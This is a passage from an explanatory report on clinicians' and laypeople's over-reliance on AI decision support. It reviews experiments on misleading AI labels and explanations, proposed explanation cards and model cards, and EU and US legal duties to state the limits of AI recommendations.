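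For exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 outperformed the participants by too much for lessons to matter much, and that its explanations already often expressed uncertainty. Showing the rules on screen without lessons may have done harm. Accuracy was 5 points lower and each question took 6 seconds longer, although the drop in accuracy was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

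The results for on-screen rules are discouraging for stated conditions, because software usually shows those on the screen too. A hospital might do better to teach its doctors a few conditions before they start using the software. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of physicians, similarly proposes a set of test cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, but calls the best way of doing this an open question.

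### Physicians who followed wrong labels

Doctors might notice more easily when an AI is wrong than crowd workers, who have little to lose and no expertise. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

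The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share given it | 89% | 56% | |
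| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians gave the drug much more often to patients with the favourable label and believed that it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

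The physicians' decisions made the error harder to see. With the working drug, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. Anyone who only counted recoveries would conclude that the labels were right. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated. This is the problem of poor overlap again, but here the advice caused it.

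That explanation doesn't apply to the useless drug, because about 21 of 30 patients would recover in both groups whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug well above zero for everyone. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* attributes this to an illusion of causality, in which people give a treatment often, see frequent recoveries and credit the treatment.

The experiments were artificial, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, so following it was reasonable at first. All of them saw labels from an AI, so the results don't show whether they would have trusted a colleague's labels less. The labels came with no reasons and no condition to check. A physician who read "highly sensitive because the patient is under 50" could at least have asked whether age was a plausible reason. Nobody has shown whether stating such a condition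 would have made the physicians more sceptical or more confident.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can increase over-reliance by making wrong advice more convincing. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox". *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, was a large test of it. Nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians looked at images of skin disease with help from an AI, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* lists the kinds of help, which included a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heatmap, and a plain-language explanation from a language model.

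DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, the language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, the explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone. So the explanations made laypeople follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. They also often made laypeople more confident in wrong answers.

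Physicians were harder to sway. The AI's prediction improved their accuracy by 25.8% on its own and by 17.7% when it came with an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This seems to fit the idea that an explanation helps people who know enough to disagree with it.

The explanations in this study were free text, which can make a weak reason sound convincing. Two other studies used explanations closer to a stated condition. They named established signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and marked where each one appeared on the image, so a dermatologist could check whether it was really there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, which had 116 participants, clinicians were no more accurate with these explanations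 than with the AI's prediction alone, but they were more confident and trusted the system more, which is a worrying combination. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and detailed explanations of this sort raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over an AI without explanations, or about half an image per dermatologist.

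### Conditions that can fail a check

Checking a stated condition against the patient might reduce a doctor's over-reliance, but the check does little to show whether the recommendation is right for that patient. The program builds the condition around the patient's recorded values, so the patient will almost always meet a condition such as "65 or over and under 92%". The doctor may catch a slipped finger clip or a typing error. Otherwise, the patient meets the condition whether the advice is right or wrong, and a doctor who feels reassured by this will be over-relying on the model.

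The condition helps only if the doctor compares it with information the model doesn't have. An exclusion such as "not for patients whose usual saturation is under 92%" makes that comparison explicit, and it will rule out some patients. In the example, the model is wrong about 160 of the 1,000 patients, and 70 of those 160 have chronic lung disease. If all 100 patients with the disease have a usual saturation under 92%, the exclusion applies to 70 of the 160 mistakes, but the doctor also has to take a second look at 30 patients for whom the advice was right.

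The other 90 mistakes would pass the check, and doctors might trust them more as a result. Suppose doctors catch 30% of all 160 mistakes without the exclusion, or 48. With it, they catch 90% of the 70 mistakes it covers but only 10% of the other 90. They would then catch 63 + 9 = 72, so the exclusion would help. If it covered only 20 mistakes, they would catch 18 + 14 = 32, fewer than without it. These percentages are invented, but they show that a checkable condition can do harm if it misses most of the mistakes.

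None of the experiments above measured these percentages for doctors. The anchors study tested students' predictions of a model, the lending study tested laypeople, and the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had no condition to check. A direct test would give doctors the same recommendations, some of them wrong. The recommendations would come with no condition, a condition that every patient on the screen meets, or a condition that also lists exclusions. Only some of the wrong recommendations should fall under an exclusion, so that researchers could measure both the mistakes that doctors newly catch and those they newly miss.

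Such a trial would be fairly cheap. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each doctor saw eight wrong recommendations, that would take about 50 doctors per group, or somewhat more because one doctor's decisions tend to be similar. The researchers could also ask half of the doctors to write down their own decision before seeing the AI's. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports this safeguard against over-reliance as a suggestion from the skin disease study.

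## Explanation cards and legal duties to state limits

People often read more into an explanation than it supports, so one remedy is to make the supplier state the explanation's limits. Günther and colleagues propose an *explanation card*, a short text that accompanies an ordinary explanation such as a counterfactual or a set of SHAP scores. The card states which cases the explanation holds for and what the reader may and may not conclude from it. The supplier, such as a bank or software company, has to work this out because it has access to the model and the applicant or doctor doesn't.

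### The loan card

The first sample card is for someone whom a bank has refused a loan. The model is a decision tree trained on old German credit records, so the amounts are in Deutsche Marks (DM). The card has five parts:

- **The suggested change.** The applicant has no savings, and should open a savings account and put 100 DM in it.
- **Monotonicity.** Saving more than 100 DM also works.
- **Stability of the suggestion.** It stays valid whatever happens to the applicant's housing or other credits, but only if they don't open a checking account.
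- **A caveat.** Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- **Stability around the applicant.** The bank also refuses similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 DM, and gives them the same advice.

Suppose the bank approves a loan when f(x) is at least t. Write x₀ for the applicant and x_C for the changed version in the suggestion. The suggestion is stable if f(x) ≥ t everywhere in some box around x_C. It is monotone in savings if adding any further amount keeps the output at or above t. The last part of the card describes a box around x₀ in which

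f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀))

so the bank refuses everyone in the box now, and would approve them all after the same change.

In the invented admission model, the counterfactual for the 72-year-old with a saturation of 89% and a urea of 5 is a saturation of 92%. A card could add that any saturation above 92% would also change the output to "don't admit", at any age, as long as the urea stays at 7 or below. The same rise of 3 points would change the output for other patients aged 65 or over with a saturation of 89% to 91% and a urea of 7 or below, but not for a patient at 88%, who would only reach 91%.

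A second sample card, for a model that predicts income, advises a person with a bachelor's degree to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The suggestion is monotone in hours worked, so it still holds if the person works more than 32, but it no longer holds if they go beyond a master's degree.

Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual with a stable region is informative, which they define as ruling out some possible outputs for other people. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because it applies only to people who match the applicant in the counterfactual exactly in everything but savings. The theorem holds however small the region is, so the card has to state the region's size.

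With a decision tree, the regions are exact and take almost no computation to find. Everyone who reaches the same end point of the tree gets the same output, so the program only has to read off the conditions along the path. A bank that used a random forest or a neural network would need a solver or sampling instead.

The condition about the checking account is strange and might well lead a bank employee to look at the model again, which seems an advantage of cards. But the sample card is unclear about age, which it mentions only in the last part. An applicant of 26 can't tell whether the advice will still hold at 27, even though Günther and colleagues' argument for cards began with an applicant who would be two years older when she reapplied. The card also supports only the claim that the model's output will be the same, and only while the bank keeps the same model.

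### The SHAP card for doctors

The medical card is for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. Suppose a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, while 53-year-old patients have scores around zero. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar scores, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

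All three conclusions can be wrong. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, older patients had higher scores for age, but raising the individual patient's age lowered the prediction. Changing the age also changed the scores for other features, possibly including chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the age scores does not show those changes.

To make the card, a program finds the 50 most similar patients and takes the ranges of their features as a local region. The patient on the full sample card has a score of 0.565, and any score above zero counts as sick. The region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, a cholesterol level of 157 to 325, and limits on several other features. Each feature has a plot with three elements:

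- Dots for the SHAP scores of the patients in the region.
- A line fitted through the dots, which estimates the feature's effect on the prediction.
- Two dotted lines for the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the program varies that feature for each patient and keeps the others fixed.

The doctor can use the fitted line to estimate the effect of a different age only if the dotted lines are close together. The same model produced a usable plot for one patient and a misleading one for another, so a doctor needs to judge each SHAP plot separately.

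Two theorems support the card. Suppose that, for each feature j, every patient in the region has a SHAP score within εⱼ of this patient's. The scores add up to the output minus a constant, so outputs in the region can differ from this patient's by at most ε₁ + … + ε_d, where d is the number of features. With four features, a tolerance of 0.05 each and an output of 0.9, everyone in the region gets at least 0.7. If the cut-off for "sick" is 0.5, they are all classified as sick, so the same-output claim is true under the stated condition that a patient is in the region.

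The other theorem concerns whether each score depends only on its own feature. If the variance left over after accounting for that feature is at most ε for every score, a sum of separate feature effects matches the model in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, so a typical error is at most about 0.1.

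The sample card doesn't state either of these tolerances. Its dots and dotted lines come from 50 patients, and nothing guarantees that the next patient in the region will stay between the lines. A plot for every feature also seems too much to read in an emergency department. Günther and colleagues hope someone will develop simpler SHAP cards.

So far they have proved the theorems and built sample cards from public data. They haven't tested the cards on users, and they leave to future work whether a card reduces misinterpretation. They cite an earlier study in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they came with regions.

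### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

The closest thing to a test of the idea involves a chatbot. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people without AI training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if only one feature varied.

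The participants read correctly what each explanation showed, but rarely noticed when it lacked the information to answer a question. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine judged a feature's importance by the shape of its curve. Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help. Some participants became surer of their mistaken reading of one explanation because a second happened to match it.

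The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tries to correct such mistakes as they arise:

1. A language model works out what the user's question is about.
2. It compares this with a stored description of what the explanation on the screen can and can't show.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can. Ordinary code computes the figures, so the language model doesn't make them up.

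Xuan and colleagues tested it online with 316 people. Each person saw either SHAP scores or curves for two practice applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Others also had to ask a chatbot at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of those six that people got right:

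| | SHAP scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that only explained limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The users of the full version also did about 13 percentage points better than the first group on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, since people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes and the others took 10. Extra practice can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, because their users took about equally long. Even with the full version, people gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

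The first row suggests that a line of small print is not enough. But the short note tested there said what the explanation shows, not what it leaves out, so this was not a test of explanation cards. Xuan and colleagues think that listing every limit at the start would overload people, and that it is better to mention a limit when it is relevant to someone's question. This is plausible for software on a doctor's screen. A bank's refusal letter isn't interactive, so a card may suit its recipient better.

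### Model cards and what clinicians want to know

An older kind of card describes a whole model. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) describes *model cards*, which Google introduced, as one- or two-page records of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. *Model Facts* is a version for clinicians, based on the boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks for patients. Both stay the same for every patient, whereas an explanation card covers one decision.

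An explanation card for the invented model could give the cut-offs of 65 years and 92%, but it couldn't exclude the patient with chronic lung disease, because the model doesn't use that diagnosis. A model card could include the line "not tested on people with chronic lung disease", though it wouldn't show the doctor that this particular recommendation depends on low oxygen.

Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Each saw three descriptions of the same model: a model card, a Model Facts sheet and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use when they publish a prediction model.

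The clinicians mainly wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had included and excluded. One gave the example of a model that doesn't apply in pregnancy or to people with a BMI over 30, and worried about losing sight of such limits in daily practice. Mingels cites an actual example, a tool for estimating the risk that breast cancer will return after treatment. Others used it to guide decisions about the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

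Both groups wanted specific warnings about inappropriate use. The forms have room for these, but the experts said developers often write them too vaguely, partly because people without clinical training can't easily judge which limits matter. The experts suggested writing the warnings with clinicians and looking for likely misuse when doctors try a prototype.

The two groups disagreed about how to enforce limits. The experts thought it safest for software to block its use on patients outside its scope, or at least to show a pop-up. Some clinicians wanted to judge the scope themselves. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests, while some people in their 60s function like people over 80. Others expected colleagues to ignore the pop-ups. The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least, but thought none of the three documents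 was enough by itself.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and all the clinicians worked in academic or specialised centres. Mingels and Penders (2026) later analysed the same interviews and found that what clinicians need to know depends on their role and the clinical situation, which suggests that no single form will suit everyone. Most of what the clinicians asked for concerned the data-support and accuracy claims, which an explanation card doesn't cover.

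### Current law in the European Union

Legal duties also differ in whether they apply to the whole system or to a single decision. None of the rules below requires a supplier to state the cases in which an individual recommendation applies, though some come close.

| Rule | Limits of the whole system | The single decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Required in the instructions for use | No condition required |
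| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | Explanation required, but no condition |
| EU data protection law | Not required | Explanation required; a counterfactual may be suitable |
| US guidance on decision support | Recommended | Recommended: how the patient fits the criteria, and what is missing |
| US device labelling | Directions for use required | No condition required |
| US model card rule | Required, but the government has proposed dropping it | No condition required |

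Article 13 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a *high-risk* system to give the organisation using it enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately, including the limits of the system's performance. A hospital would therefore learn what the software is for and where it performs poorly, but not necessarily the conditions under which a particular recommendation would stay the same. Günther and colleagues think explanation cards could help suppliers comply. In practice, most suppliers will follow technical standards, which European standards bodies are still writing.

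These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Günther and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products.

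Under Article 86, if an organisation uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that seriously harms someone's interests, that person can ask for a clear explanation. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, which could leave out some medical software.

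Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

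The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is essentially a counterfactual, and the closest any EU rule comes to a stated condition. But the Court only suggested it, and did not ask for the range in which the counterfactual stays valid, which explanation cards add.

SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Hollow Explanation*, reports that a revised EU directive on consumer credit places a further duty on lenders from 20 November 2026. It entitles consumers to a clear explanation of a credit assessment, and to a review by a person, whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if the decision isn't fully automated. This explanation, too, covers only the single decision, and lenders have no duty to state the range of cases it applies to.

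### Current rules in the United States

In the United States, a supplier's duties depend first on whether its software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on this question, and the current version dates from 29 January 2026. Software for clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
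2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports the clinician's judgement instead of replacing or directing it.
4. The clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends naming the intended patients, describing the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients, and naming groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. These limits apply to the whole system.

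The FDA also recommends that each output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. It adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. In the FDA's example of software for kidney failure, the output includes both this match and a note of any expected information missing from the record, which comes close to stating when the recommendation applies. Such a note would also help with the heart failure program that treats an unrecorded illness as absent, because the doctor would see that nobody had recorded whether the patient has asthma.

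The FDA's examples of software that can avoid device status include a program that lists guideline-based options for adults with pneumonia symptoms. A program that outputs only "Admit" would normally fail the third criterion because it gives a specific directive, although the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician has no time to review the basis for the recommendation. The invented model's status would therefore probably depend on how quickly the doctor has to decide.

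If the software is a device, its labelling must give adequate directions for use and stay within the uses the FDA has authorised. Like a drug label, this labelling describes the product as a whole.

Under a separate rule, developers who supply predictive AI as part of government-certified health record software must provide detailed information about the AI, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Officials call this information an AI "model card". The health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, proposed abolishing the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). The public could comment until 27 February 2026, and the office's website still listed the change as a proposal in late August.

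### Cost, disclosure and boilerplate

ASTP/ONC's main argument is cost. It expects its changes as a whole to reduce the burden on developers and healthcare providers. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office also cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance made a similar complaint, saying that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back new tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

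The point about utility is fair, and it also applies to explanation cards, since nobody has tested whether they help. But that is a better reason to run a trial than to give up. Once a program has found the regions, it can fill in a card's text template, but clinicians who know what can go wrong have to spend time writing warnings such as "not for patients whose usual saturation is under 92%".

Companies may also object that stating conditions reveals how their model works. A loan card describes some of the conditions under which the bank refuses applicants and some under which it approves them. A decision tree with ten levels has at most 1,024 end points, so a competitor who collected enough varied cards could reconstruct much of it. Applicants could also pass the savings test by borrowing 100 DM for a day.

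The Court of Justice has ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation. If applicants can game the savings test with borrowed money, the test is a poor measure of whether they will repay, even if it is kept secret.

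Boilerplate is the hardest problem to solve by law. SmarterArticles warns of explanations that are technically correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the person who receives them. Even the sample loan card has a weak caveat, that changes in the applicant's job or number of dependants "may alter the loan decision". The bank has the model and could work out which changes matter. The FDA's approach gives companies a reason to describe their software's limits, because doing so helps to keep the software from counting as a device. But if it doesn't count as a device, the FDA doesn't review the description as it would a device's.

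Drug labeling rules prevent some of this by allowing only known hazards as contraindications, and a similar rule for software would stop suppliers from listing every conceivable problem. Doctors won't be able to apply a warning if the supplier can't, so before buying, a hospital can also give the supplier the records of 100 recent patients and ask which of them each warning excludes.
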